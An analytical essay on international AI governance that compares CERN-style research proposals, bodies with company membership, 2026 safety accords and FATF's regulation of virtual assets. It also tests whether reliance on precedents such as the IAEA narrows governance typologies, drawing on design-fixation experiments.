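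AI differs on both counts. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on books about governing technology, Chesterman (2025) argues that the most important divide in AI may be between the public and private sectors. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2022. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. About 70% of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from about 20% two decades ago.

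A public laboratory would have to catch up with these companies or borrow from them, and catching up is expensive. Haydn Belfield estimated in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the largest training run possible by 2030 would require a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. CERN's budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, so it would need more than half a century to spend even $100 billion.

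An AI laboratory would also find CERN's rules on openness and military work harder to keep. If it published the weights of a highly capable model, anyone could use them, including armies and criminals. It could refuse military contracts, but a model good at finding flaws in software is useful to attackers whatever its makers intended.

An AI institute might have to rent computing power from a company whose products it was supposed to test, a problem CERN never had with its suppliers. Some of the largest sellers of computing power, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models. Llewellyn Smith expects an AI institute to spend most of its equipment budget on computing, and notes that relying on one vendor would make the systems more compatible but would make it harder to share contracts among members.

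### Seven versions of a CERN for AI

The Institute for Law & AI's review describes many proposals for joint research. The table compares five of them with the AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues and a plan by Belfield.

| Proposal | Who would take part | Who would supply models and computing |
|---|---|---|
| Slusallek's "CERN for AI" | Scientific collaborators | The collaborators, who would share data and knowledge freely |
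| UN AI Research Organization (Kemp and colleagues) | An organisation within the UN | The organisation, which would build AI in the public interest |
| LAION's supercomputing facility | The United States and allied countries | The facility, with at least 100,000 advanced chips |
| Stix's European "megaproject" | A headquarters and affiliated laboratories | Shared resources from the headquarters, with most research in the laboratories |
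| Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium | An international consortium | The consortium, which would run the world's only advanced AI facility |
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Governments, companies and civil society | AI developers, under agreements, with computing from the project |
| Allied public-private partnership (Belfield) | The United States, its allies and companies | The partnership, which would gradually absorb other frontier projects |

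The proposals differ in membership even when they share CERN as a precedent. Precedent bias does not easily explain this, because a precedent that strongly shaped the proposals should have made them more alike. The source of the AI models is a better guide to whether companies belong. Most of the designs that would build their own AI can do without companies, whereas the Safety Project needs models that companies already have. Belfield's partnership would also build its own models, but he wants it to take over work that companies are doing now.

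Leaving companies out may also be deliberate, since a writer who wants a public alternative to the large AI companies has a reason to deny them a vote. LAION, a non-profit network that promotes open-source AI, wants elected institutions in the participating countries to oversee the facility it proposes.

The public alternatives would struggle to keep up, though. At the rate assumed earlier for the American reporting threshold, LAION's 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which Belfield thought might be possible by 2030, would take the same chips about 160 years. Newer chips would shorten that considerably, but LAION would have to keep buying them.

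Ho and colleagues avoid this expense by borrowing models, which makes their project depend on the companies' consent. They recognize that a company might refuse because a visiting researcher could steal a model's weights, imitate the model by training another on its answers, or learn enough about its design to reproduce it. They suggest giving each researcher only the access that the work requires. Researchers can often test a model for dangerous abilities through the interface that customers use. Studying its internal workings requires the weights, but an older and less sensitive model may be enough.

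The project would also depart from CERN's rule on publication. It would publish findings relevant to safety, but its members could jointly own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. Miotti's consortium would depart much further from that rule, and is closer to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in the 1940s than to CERN. It would share breakthroughs only after demonstrating that they were safe, while a moratorium would stop everyone else from training models above a set amount of computing.

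In the Safety Project, formal membership would matter less than these access agreements. A company with one vote among thirty could be outvoted every time and still stop the research by withdrawing its model. Ho and colleagues list access to models among the project's main challenges, but they do not say what would happen if a company withdrew.

### Europe's plans

European researchers have lobbied for a CERN for AI since 2018. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and described the scheme as a public-private partnership akin to a CERN for AI. Companies would help pay for the sites and would use them. That November the Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute that pools computing power, data and researchers for the use of AI in science. Neither project has CERN's structure of a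 treaty, a council of member states and contributions based on national income.

Most recently, eight European groups agreed in Paris to collaborate on AI, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (3 December 2026). Their stated aim is to "win the AI race". CERN's founders also wanted to catch up with the United States, so Europe has kept CERN's original motive while mostly dropping its rule excluding companies.

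### Organisations where companies have seats

All five of the main precedents admit only states as members, except that FATF also admits regional organisations. Companies do take part in other well-known international bodies, which divide power in very different ways.

| Body | Who votes | What companies get |
|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | Government, employer and worker delegates, each individually | One of every four votes at the annual conference, through employers' organisations |
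| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | States, at its treaty conferences | Paid membership and a part in drafting technical standards |
| Gavi | In 2023, a board of 27 voting members | Two seats for vaccine makers, one of them for makers in developing countries |
| Global Fund | A board of 20 voting members | One seat for the private sector |
| ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names | A board of 16 voting directors | A part in choosing some of the directors |

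The ILO gives companies the most formal power over rules. Adopting a labour convention takes two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, employers have 25% of the votes. They cannot block a convention alone, but they can if about one in six government delegates joins them. Governments have 50%, so they need support from employers or workers to adopt a convention. A convention binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that voted against it can stay out.

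Giving employers and workers seats in national delegations would be difficult to copy for AI. Every country has employers and workers, but few have a company that builds frontier models, so in most delegations the industry seat would go to a company that only uses AI. It is also unclear who would take the workers' place as an organised group with opposing interests, since users of AI have nothing like trade unions.

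The Global Fund uses another method to keep companies from dominating. Its board has two groups of ten votes, one for donors and one for recipient countries, civil society and affected communities. A decision needs two-thirds of each group, or seven votes in each if everyone is present. The private sector's seat is in the donor group, so it would need three more votes from that group to block a decision. At Gavi, vaccine makers have a conflict of interest because they help run an organisation that buys their products, so they have to stay out of decisions in which they have a stake.

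Governments have no vote in ICANN. They advise its board through a committee, and the board needs at least 60% of its votes to reject advice that the committee gives unanimously.

#### What the typologies took from them

Typologies cite most of these bodies, but for their functions. Ho and colleagues mention the ITU as an organisation that sets standards and helps countries apply them, and Gavi and the Global Fund as ways to distribute a technology. Maas and Villalobos, in their review for the Institute for Law & AI, list the ITU as an overlooked example of norm-setting. They also report that Turner recommends ICANN as a model because it has produced workable internet policy. They do not use the ILO as an example of any of their seven models, although Findlay recommends it in Microsoft's volume.

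The ILO's absence fits precedent bias, since the typologies leave out the body with the strongest example of votes for companies. The other four fit less well. Writers considered these organisations but did not discuss who votes in them, so the choice of precedents does not explain the omission. A typology sorted by function may have no place for this information, because two organisations can set the same standards under completely different voting rules.

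#### Chesterman's objections

ICANN also appears in Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You*, which presents it as a success of cooperation between governments, companies and the public. Chesterman replies that ICANN may be transparent and innovative, but its task is "exceptionally narrow and easily defined". It settles questions about unique identifiers on the internet. Two companies cannot have the same domain name, so everyone gains from a single list, whereas people disagree about what AI should be allowed to do.

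This is a strong objection to a body modelled on ICANN that would regulate AI in general. It has less force against giving companies a role in one narrow technical task, such as keeping a common list of AI incidents. It also does not apply to the ILO, which has dealt with working hours, child labour and many other issues for over a century.

Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, argues more generally that organisations like the UN are often ill-suited to direct participation by companies, and "often vehemently opposed" to it. His example is the General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, from March 2024. It calls on states and, where applicable, "other stakeholders" to avoid AI systems that pose undue risks to human rights, but only encourages companies to obey the laws that already apply to them.

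The ILO and the ITU seem to contradict Chesterman, since both are UN agencies, but they are older than the UN and brought their arrangements with them. The founders of Gavi, the Global Fund and ICANN, which date from 1998 to 2002, gave companies a role. The first two are now Swiss foundations, and ICANN is a Californian non-profit corporation. This pattern supports Chesterman and offers a second explanation for state-only membership. A writer who hopes that the UN will create an AI agency has reason to leave companies out, whether or not the model is the IAEA.

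### Two agreements that companies signed

In 2026 companies joined two agreements on AI safety without becoming members of an institution. One was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, produced at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

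The developers promised to:

- disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks
- support tests by qualified independent evaluators, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"
- build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use
- set up internal governance with defined responsibilities and independent oversight

Policymakers, researchers and developers also agreed to share information about serious incidents and to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The companies will have some influence because they will help write the framework. The declaration includes no process for settling disagreements among signatories about the framework, and it leaves binding safety standards to national authorities. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power,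 and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a domestic agreement, but it covers some of the most important developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. These commitments are voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving the accord legal force.

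President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Any company executives who sat on it would have a formal role, which the voluntary commitments do not give them.

Neither the Paris Call nor the White House Accord gives companies a vote on rules, but companies may not want one. They can refuse to sign a voluntary agreement if they dislike its terms, and Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call but accepted the White House Accord. In an organisation like the ILO, the same companies would have a quarter of the votes, and the other members could outvote them.

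## FATF: a body with no material to inspect

Money is at least as intangible as software. Most of it exists as entries in private banks' records, it can cross a border in seconds, and criminals change how they move it when regulators catch up. FATF has worked against money laundering for 37 years without a physical stock to count. A writer who used it as a model for AI would start with an example of governing something intangible through the companies that handle it. The precedent-bias hypothesis therefore fits FATF worse than it fits the other four organisations.

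### A club without a treaty

FATF began as a temporary group, and ministers made it open-ended only in 2019. By its own terms, FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) creates no legal rights or obligations. FATF lists 38 member countries and territories, including the United States, China and India, although it suspended Russia in February 2023. The European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council are also members (Digital Watch, *Financial Action Task Force*). Companies are not members, but FATF consults them, partly through an annual forum.

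The members meet three times a year and decide by consensus. Nine regional bodies extend the system to 205 jurisdictions, so about 167 of them are supposed to follow standards they have no vote on. The regional bodies can attend even the closed sessions, which gives these governments some indirect influence.

FATF's standards are its 40 Recommendations, most of which concern what governments should require of private firms. Banks have to identify their customers, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, keep records and report suspicious transactions to a national agency. FATF assesses governments and leaves it to them to supervise the banks.

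### How governments examine one another

FATF checks compliance through "mutual evaluations", in which assessors from other countries review a government's laws and how well those laws work. The government sends information in advance, and the assessors then visit. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, the country can comment on the draft report and meet the assessors, and independent reviewers also read the draft, but only the assessors decide its text and proposed ratings. They then present the report to FATF's members.

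The assessors rate a country's laws and their effectiveness separately, because a country can have an excellent statute and no prosecutions. FATF's ministers describe the organization as the first global standard-setter to assess both, although ICAO's audits also cover practice.

FATF's earlier rounds of evaluations took ten years on average, according to its *Handout 5th Round Procedures*, and the current round should take six. Under the procedures that FATF (2022) adopted, a country has three years after its evaluation to fix the problems. If it does not, it automatically faces further measures, which can include a public statement of FATF's concerns.

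### Why non-members comply

FATF's main sanction is to put a country on one of two public lists. In October 2026 the black list contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, according to *International cooperation* (2026) by the Finnish financial supervisor, FIN-FSA. FATF wants governments to make their banks end correspondent relationships (the links banks use to make payments abroad for one another) with North Korean banks, but for Myanmar it asks only for extra checks.

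Countries on the grey list have agreed to an action plan with deadlines. FATF's *grey list* (2026) had 22 entries in June. None were FATF members, though FATF has listed members before, including Turkey and South Africa. Adding or removing a country requires consensus (Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority, 2025). In October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and put Vietnam on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

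Officially, the grey list carries no penalty. FATF does not ask for extra checks on listed countries and opposes cutting off entire classes of customers. Banks often do less business with these countries anyway, perhaps because a small foreign client earns them less than the added scrutiny costs. A government outside FATF can ignore the organisation, but its banks still need to do business with foreign banks.

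This pressure works slowly, and not everywhere. Monaco left the list a little over two years after committing to reform, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo took four. Haiti and Cameroon have missed all their deadlines. Iran has failed to address most of its 2016 plan, but heavy sanctions had already cut it off from much of the banking system, so it probably had less to lose.

### Cryptocurrencies and Recommendation 15

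Cryptocurrencies tested whether FATF could cope with a new technology. FATF calls them "virtual assets" and regulates them through the exchanges and other firms that trade, transfer or hold them for customers. In October 2018 it amended Recommendation 15 to cover these assets and firms, and in June 2019 it adopted a note setting out the details. Eight months is quick compared with ICAO's two decades of work on drones, but FATF started late, when Bitcoin was almost ten years old.

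One of the new requirements, the "Travel Rule", extends an existing rule about bank payments. Suppose a customer of one exchange sends Bitcoin to a customer of another exchange abroad. The public record of Bitcoin transactions shows only that one address paid another. The rule requires the first exchange to obtain identifying information about the sender and the recipient, keep it, and pass it to the second exchange immediately and securely. If the second exchange is in a country without the rule, it may have no system for receiving the information. If the recipient holds the Bitcoin in an "unhosted wallet", without using an exchange, there is no second company to receive the information.

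FATF (2026) reports that by April 2026 assessors had rated 149 jurisdictions on Recommendation 15. They found one compliant, 51 largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 non-compliant. The table combines the top two ratings and compares them with the number of governments that say they have passed a Travel Rule law.

| Year | Compliant or largely compliant | Report having a Travel Rule law |
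|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25 of 98 (26%) | 35 of 90 (39%) |
| 2024 | 33 of 130 (25%) | 65 of 94 (69%) |
| 2025 | 41 of 138 (30%) | 85 of 117 (73%) |
| 2026 | 52 of 149 (35%) | 91 of 109 (83%) |

The share with good ratings has risen by about three percentage points a year. At that rate, the remaining two-thirds would need another 21 years. This extrapolation is crude because the group of assessed countries keeps changing and latecomers can copy other countries' laws.

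Travel Rule laws have spread much faster than enforcement. Of the 91 governments with a law, 55 had taken no supervisory or enforcement action under it. The remaining 36 had, out of 205 jurisdictions in the network. Some of the other jurisdictions ban the business altogether, and 58 did not answer the survey.

Governments' own accounts can also differ widely from outside assessments. In the survey, 95 of 130 respondents (73%) said they require virtual-asset firms to have a licence or register, while assessors found a satisfactory requirement in only 59 of 149 jurisdictions (40%). FATF attributes some of the difference to assessments that predate recent laws and to inconsistent answers. Even so, a gap this large is a reason for caution about AI proposals that would let states report on themselves, the least intrusive option that Ho and colleagues consider.

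#### When there is no company to regulate

Criminals have adapted in the meantime. Many now use stablecoins, virtual assets designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Some issuers can freeze a stablecoin at the authorities' request. After one issuer froze over $29 million in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial conglomerate, the conglomerate launched its own stablecoin and marketed it as immune to freezing.

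FATF has more trouble with decentralised finance, in which software on a blockchain does the work of an exchange or a lender. Its standards apply if someone controls the service, even if that person is hard to identify, but not if the service is truly decentralised. In the survey, 44 of 142 jurisdictions said their measures extend to decentralised finance. Four require these services to be licensed or registered, and two have licensed or registered one.

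Open-weight AI models, whose weights anyone can download, raise the same difficulty. A government can put duties on the developer before release, but afterwards a user can run the model without going through a company. FATF warns that criminals may run open-weight models on their own hardware to get around the safeguards on commercial AI services.

FATF's experience therefore suggests that governments can agree within months on rules for an intangible, fast-changing technology. They then need years to pass the laws, train supervisors and find the people they are supposed to regulate. An AI body that only sped up the drafting of rules would still have most of this work ahead of it.

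### What AI proposals took from FATF

Ho and colleagues took from FATF mainly the idea of checking whether countries have adopted the right rules. FATF's figures on virtual assets suggest that checking whether anyone enforces those rules is more important.

FATF's standards require banks to report suspicious behaviour, but collecting such reports from companies is not among the eight functions that Ho and colleagues list. A similar rule could require AI companies to tell a national agency when a customer repeatedly seeks help with a biological weapon. The agency could then warn its counterparts abroad, since a customer banned by one company can go to another.

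FATF's informality has also received little attention. Maas and Villalobos, in their review for the Institute for Law & AI, ask whether an AI organisation needs a formal founding or could begin as an informal club, but they leave the question to later research. FATF is a useful example of such a club because it gained worldwide influence without any parliament ratifying a treaty.

FATF's lists would be harder to copy. They work best against small economies that depend on foreign banks, and no G20 country was on either list in October 2026. The most advanced AI developers are in the United States and China, which would be founding members of any serious AI equivalent. If that body also decided by consensus, either country could block its own listing.

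#### Customer checks for computing power

The most direct borrowing from finance is the proposal that companies renting out computing power should run know-your-customer checks. Microsoft's framework includes these checks, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want checks on people who buy chips.

A provider that followed the banking model would verify a customer's identity, find out who owns the company behind the account, and then track how much computing the customer used. If the total approached a legal threshold, the provider would ask what the customer was training and whether the government knew about it, and report any customer who gave no satisfactory answer. These checks would complement chip counts, which can show who owns the hardware but not who is renting it.

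Money launderers evade this kind of system by breaking large sums into small ones, and an AI developer could do the same with computing. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, a customer could use 2 × 10²⁵ at each of six providers, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶, and each provider would see only a fifth of the threshold. Splitting a training run this way is technically difficult, but providers could not detect it unless they or their governments shared information.

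Resellers are another weak point. FATF describes offshore exchanges that pose as retail customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges, then use those accounts to process other people's transactions. A company could similarly rent computing power and resell it to a developer that the original provider would have refused. A version of the Travel Rule might help by requiring each reseller to pass on the final user's identity. But a developer that owns its chips needs no provider, much as the holder of an unhosted wallet needs no exchange.

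Customer checks come from banking, where nobody counts a physical stock, yet their advocates in AI still apply them to chips. This makes it less likely that the IAEA's example caused the reliance on computing power.

### The Financial Stability Board

Mutual evaluations show whether countries follow the existing rules, but those rules may miss the next danger, as banking standards did before the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), founded in 2009 in response, looks for such dangers across the whole financial system. Like FATF, it has no founding treaty. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators, so the people who discuss a warning can often act on it at home.

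For AI, the "emergent global stability risks" that Microsoft has in mind might include a flaw in one model that thousands of businesses depend on, or unexpected cooperation between AI agents from different companies. Such risks arise from how systems interact, so a developer can meet every safety standard and still contribute to one. The UN's scientific panel could describe the danger but not order anyone to act on it.

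The FSB's record is a reason for modest expectations. The FSB publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and these banks face stricter requirements. Regulators had correctly included Credit Suisse on the list, but it still needed an emergency takeover in March 2023.

### Bank examiners at Anthropic

AI companies have also begun to borrow from bank supervision. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It likened them to resident bank examiners, officials who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

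The comparison is apt on access, but a bank examiner works for a government and has legal powers, whereas METR is a non-profit whose access began with the company's consent. An AI body modelled on FATF would assess whether each government had competent examiners and whether companies had to let them in, rather than supply examiners of its own.

### One gap out of three

FATF clearly has only one of the three alleged gaps, state-only membership, and it makes an exception for two regional organisations. It has never depended on countable materials. It also deals with methods that change quickly. Its members have been slow to carry out the rules on virtual assets, but it keeps revising its guidance as new problems appear.

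The five organisations therefore do not all share the three gaps. At most, all five bar companies from joining, and some of the AI proposals modelled on them admit companies anyway. The hypothesis could still hold for writers who looked only at the IAEA. But Ho and colleagues and Microsoft both cite FATF, so both had an example of governing something that inspectors cannot count.

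## Whether starting from examples narrows what is proposed

Ho and colleagues and Microsoft could both have drawn on FATF's example but still relied on computing power, so authors do not always use a helpful precedent. An unsuitable precedent may also do no harm, and there is precedent bias only if authors who start from the IAEA or ICAO propose less than they otherwise would. The relevant evidence comes from experiments in which psychologists showed people examples and counted what they copied, and from writers on AI governance who started from something other than the usual organisations.

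### Designers who copied the flaws

In 1991 Jansson and Smith asked engineering students to design a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a cheap, spill-proof coffee cup. Half the students saw an example design first. Smith recalls in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas* that both groups produced the same number of designs, but that students who had seen the example were far more likely to use its features. Jansson and Smith called this "design fixation".

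The students copied mistakes as well. The example measuring cup lacked a necessary overflow device, and students who saw it tended to leave the device out too. The example coffee cup had a mouthpiece and a leaky straw, and students who saw it used these features even though the experimenters had pointed out the faults and told them not to use either one. The measuring cup is the closest parallel to precedent bias, because its flaw was an omission. A final experiment found fixation among professional engineers.

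Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, measured the effect of seeing examples on tasks that had no correct answer. They gave 94 psychology students 20 minutes to invent toys and another 20 to invent creatures for an imaginary planet. About half the students first spent 90 seconds looking at three examples of each. The example creatures looked different from one another, but all had four legs, antennae and a tail. On average, each of these features appeared in 24% of the creatures drawn by students who had seen the examples and 11% of those drawn by students who had not. For toys, where the shared features were a ball, electronics and vigorous exercise, the figures were 35% and 22%.

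If the students who saw no examples show what the rest would have done, nearly half of the matching features in the creatures (11 out of 24) and almost two-thirds in the toys (22 out of 35) would have appeared anyway. For the same reason, a typology's resemblance to the IAEA is weak evidence of copying. Better evidence would require a comparison with authors who did not start from the IAEA.

A later experiment in the same series tested whether students copied because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Four groups of 20 students drew creatures.

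| Group | Creatures with a tail | Average for the three features |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 16% | 16% |
| Examples, no further instruction | 34% | 25% |
| Examples, told to be as different as possible | 53% | 33% |
| Examples, told to produce similar ideas | 62% | 44% |

Students who were trying to be different still copied more than students who had seen no examples. The gap between the first two groups was only marginally significant this time. With 20 students in each group, the exact percentages mean little.

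Smith explains the effect through memory. A recently seen idea comes to mind first, each recall makes it easier to recall again, and other ideas become harder to reach. He illustrates this with the psychologist Luchins's puzzles, in which people measure out a volume of water using three jars. With jars of 8, 35 and 3 units, they can get 21 by filling the second jar, then using it to fill the first jar once and the third twice (35 − 8 − 3 − 3). The same method solves the next eight puzzles. The last puzzle has jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and asks for 25. The old method gives 42, and people used to it tend to miss the easy answer, 28 − 3. An author who has learned from the IAEA to look for material to count might similarly keep looking for it after that method has stopped working.

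Knowing about a flaw in an example may not be enough to design around it. The students who used the forbidden straws knew what was wrong with the example. Ho likewise warned that AI technologies would be unlike aviation or nuclear technology, but those precedents may still have misled him.

A fuller warning might work better. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) gave 12 teams of master's students three of the 1991 problems. Teams that had learned about fixation and its effects copied fewer elements of the examples than the control teams did (p = 0.025). The experiment was small, but it suggests that the 1993 warning failed because it was only three sentences long.

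Examples also have benefits. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories of idea, but their ideas were more novel. This trade-off could suit someone designing a single AI agency, but it is worse for someone writing a typology, who has to cover the categories.

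### From coffee cups to treaties

Designing a coffee cup in a laboratory is very different from writing about international institutions. *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) points out that most fixation studies look at the earliest stage of design, and usually at physical products. People writing a typology work for months, show drafts to colleagues and can change their minds. The extra time may help them, since Smith reports that misleading clues in word puzzles lose some of their effect when people return to the puzzle later. The students also had to be original, but an AI agency does not, and if ICAO has a good procedure, it is sensible to copy it.

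Authors also choose their own precedents, whereas the experimenters assigned examples at random. In an earlier study by Ward, people who said they had based their imaginary creatures on real animals produced less innovative ones. Smith and colleagues note that starting from real animals may not have caused this, because less inventive people may be more inclined to start that way. Similarly, a cautious author may choose the IAEA as a precedent and also propose little, without either causing the other.

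The experiments do resemble the typologies in one respect. The example creatures shared three features and differed in the rest, and the five organisations all exclude companies from membership but differ in most other ways. If fixation affects authors as it does students, company membership should be what the typologies omit most consistently. But Ho and colleagues cite all five organisations and still propose two institutions that companies would help to run.

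Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) studies people who more closely resemble those who write typologies. It examines how President Johnson's advisers used history in 1965 when deciding how far to intervene in Vietnam. Khong argues that an analogy defines the problem, suggests what is at stake and supplies a remedy, along with an assessment of the remedy's chances of success, morality and risks. The Korean War suggested that intervention could succeed but that too much force might bring in China, which helps to explain why Johnson chose gradual escalation over heavier bombing.

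Comparing AI with nuclear weapons can define the problem as a dangerous capability spreading between states and suggest inspection as the remedy. But advisers can also cite history to defend a choice they have already made, and Khong needed documents and interviews to argue that the analogies came before the decisions. A published typology does not contain such evidence.

Treaty drafters often copy from earlier treaties. Allee and Elsig, in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), compared the texts of several hundred trade agreements. Most of the agreements took the majority of their wording from an earlier one, and at least 100 took 80% or more from a single treaty. Copying was most common among governments with little capacity to draft their own text, and among powerful ones that wanted to spread their preferred rules.

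Unlike design fixation, copying from earlier trade agreements is deliberate. It is also less risky than copying would be for AI, since a new trade agreement covers much the same issues as the last one. Researchers who write typologies have fewer reasons to copy, because they have no negotiating deadline and academic journals reward originality. If copying limits AI governance, it may do so mainly at a later stage, when officials turn a typology into a legal text. Even then they can be selective, as governments were when they borrowed from the IPCC for the UN's AI panel.

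### Four works with other starting points

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, begins with three questions about any new AI institution: what it is for, which countries belong to it, and what equipment and staff it needs. She answers the question of purpose with four roles:

- a coordinator, which brings together the efforts of its members
- an analyser, which collects information and identifies gaps
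- a developer, which writes policies to fill those gaps
- an investigator, which checks whether governments and companies follow the rules

She defines each role before she looks for existing examples, and her examples include none of the five usual organisations. Her examples of investigators include the European Court of Auditors, Amnesty International and the inspectors general who audit American federal agencies. She has no close match for the developer, because governments normally write policy inside their own departments, whereas she wants an outside body that looks for blind spots on its own initiative and has a mandate longer than an election cycle. If the hypothesis is right, authors who do not start from organisations should find it easier to derive a function without a precedent, as she does here.

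Stix also addresses intangibility and speed. She wants institutions to have their own computing power and technical staff so they can test claims about AI without relying on the companies that make them. An investigator could have the legal right to see internal documents. In her European version, the developer would watch for new kinds of high-risk AI and propose adding them to the list in the EU's AI Act, then a draft.

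In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis and colleagues (2024) start from problems. They ask four questions about each of nine areas of AI policy: whether harm crosses borders, whether companies could escape the rules by moving, whether some countries lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national systems need to work together. They find a strong case for international action on incident monitoring, model testing, risk management, labelling of AI-generated content and oversight of companies that provide computing power. They find the case for action on chip distribution weaker or mixed.

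That result partly supports the claim of precedent bias. Without an organisation to copy, Dennis and colleagues gave priority to incidents, which Ho and colleagues left out of their functions, and were lukewarm about chips, which someone using the IAEA as a model would rank near the top. But they also favoured overseeing the providers of computing power. People who study AI governance are interested in computing power whether or not they compare it to uranium.

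Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, uses precedents, but mostly different ones. He first sets out five choices that have divided people in AI policy since about 2016:

- central or decentralised control
- strong or light enforcement
- rules that adapt or rules that last
- leadership by companies or control shared with the public
- a narrow focus on technical problems or a broad one on social harm

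He then describes how four other fields have made these choices: aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software.

Organic food illustrates a risk that the usual five organisations do not, because private auditors do much of the checking, and producers sometimes hire their own and can choose ones who are likely to be lenient. Schiff sees a similar arrangement in AI, where companies hire auditing firms that critics accuse of acting as consultants. An author who knew only the IAEA, whose inspectors work for an international agency, might not think to guard against companies choosing lenient auditors. The example of open-source software adds the possibility that people can oversee code by reading it, without a regulator or formal enforcement.

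Schiff suggests that AI may be so different that "we may have the least to learn from precedent", but concludes that there is much to learn from other fields.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, relies on precedents more than any of these writers. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites them article by article. The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, limit the size of training runs and track chips to enforce the limits. These measures fit the hypothesis that relying on precedent restricts proposals to things inspectors can count. But the treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, and research is at least as hard to count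 as software, so the hypothesis fails in this case.

### Comparing the gaps

The table compares the three typologies with the frameworks by Stix and Schiff. It leaves out Dennis and colleagues, who rank issues without designing an institution, and MIRI's draft, which is a single treaty rather than a survey of options. "Yes" means the framework gives the task to an institution or describes a way to do it. "Partly" means it discusses the task, or reports someone else's proposal, without incorporating it. The ratings are the author's reading, and another reader could fairly dispute several of them.

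| | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos | Microsoft | Stix | Schiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Needs | Other people's proposals | Organisations | Roles | Policy choices |
| Overseeing things nobody can count | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Revising rules quickly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Companies as members | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Emergencies | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
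| Settling disputes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Autonomous AI agents | No | No | No | No | No |

The hardest rating to decide was whether Ho and colleagues' design deals with things nobody can count. Their most intrusive form of monitoring is to find and inspect large data centres, which is close to what the IAEA does and would earn only a "partly". They get a "yes" because other parts of their design work without counting hardware. The Governance Organization could check whether countries have adopted the right rules, researchers in the Safety Project would test the models themselves, and the Collaborative could use AI to defend against AI. None of this would catch a government that was hiding a dangerous model, but the same is true of every framework in the table.

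The most useful comparison is between Microsoft and Stix. Microsoft started from organisations and Stix from roles, so if precedent bias is at work, Microsoft should have more gaps. Both get a "no" on company membership, disputes and agents. Stix does better on intangibility and on revising rules, as the hypothesis predicts, but Microsoft does better on emergencies because it studied the Financial Stability Board. Stix mentions the need for a fast response to a crisis such as COVID-19 but does not assign that response to any of her four roles.

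Two of Stix's gaps can be explained without a misleading precedent. She mainly considers institutions that governments set up, so it is natural for the members to be countries. She also puts enforcement outside the scope of her paper, giving the European Court of Justice as an example of an enforcer. Her worked example is an agency of the European Union, which already has that court, so she had little need to invent a way of settling disputes. These explanations are reasons to be careful with the comparison.

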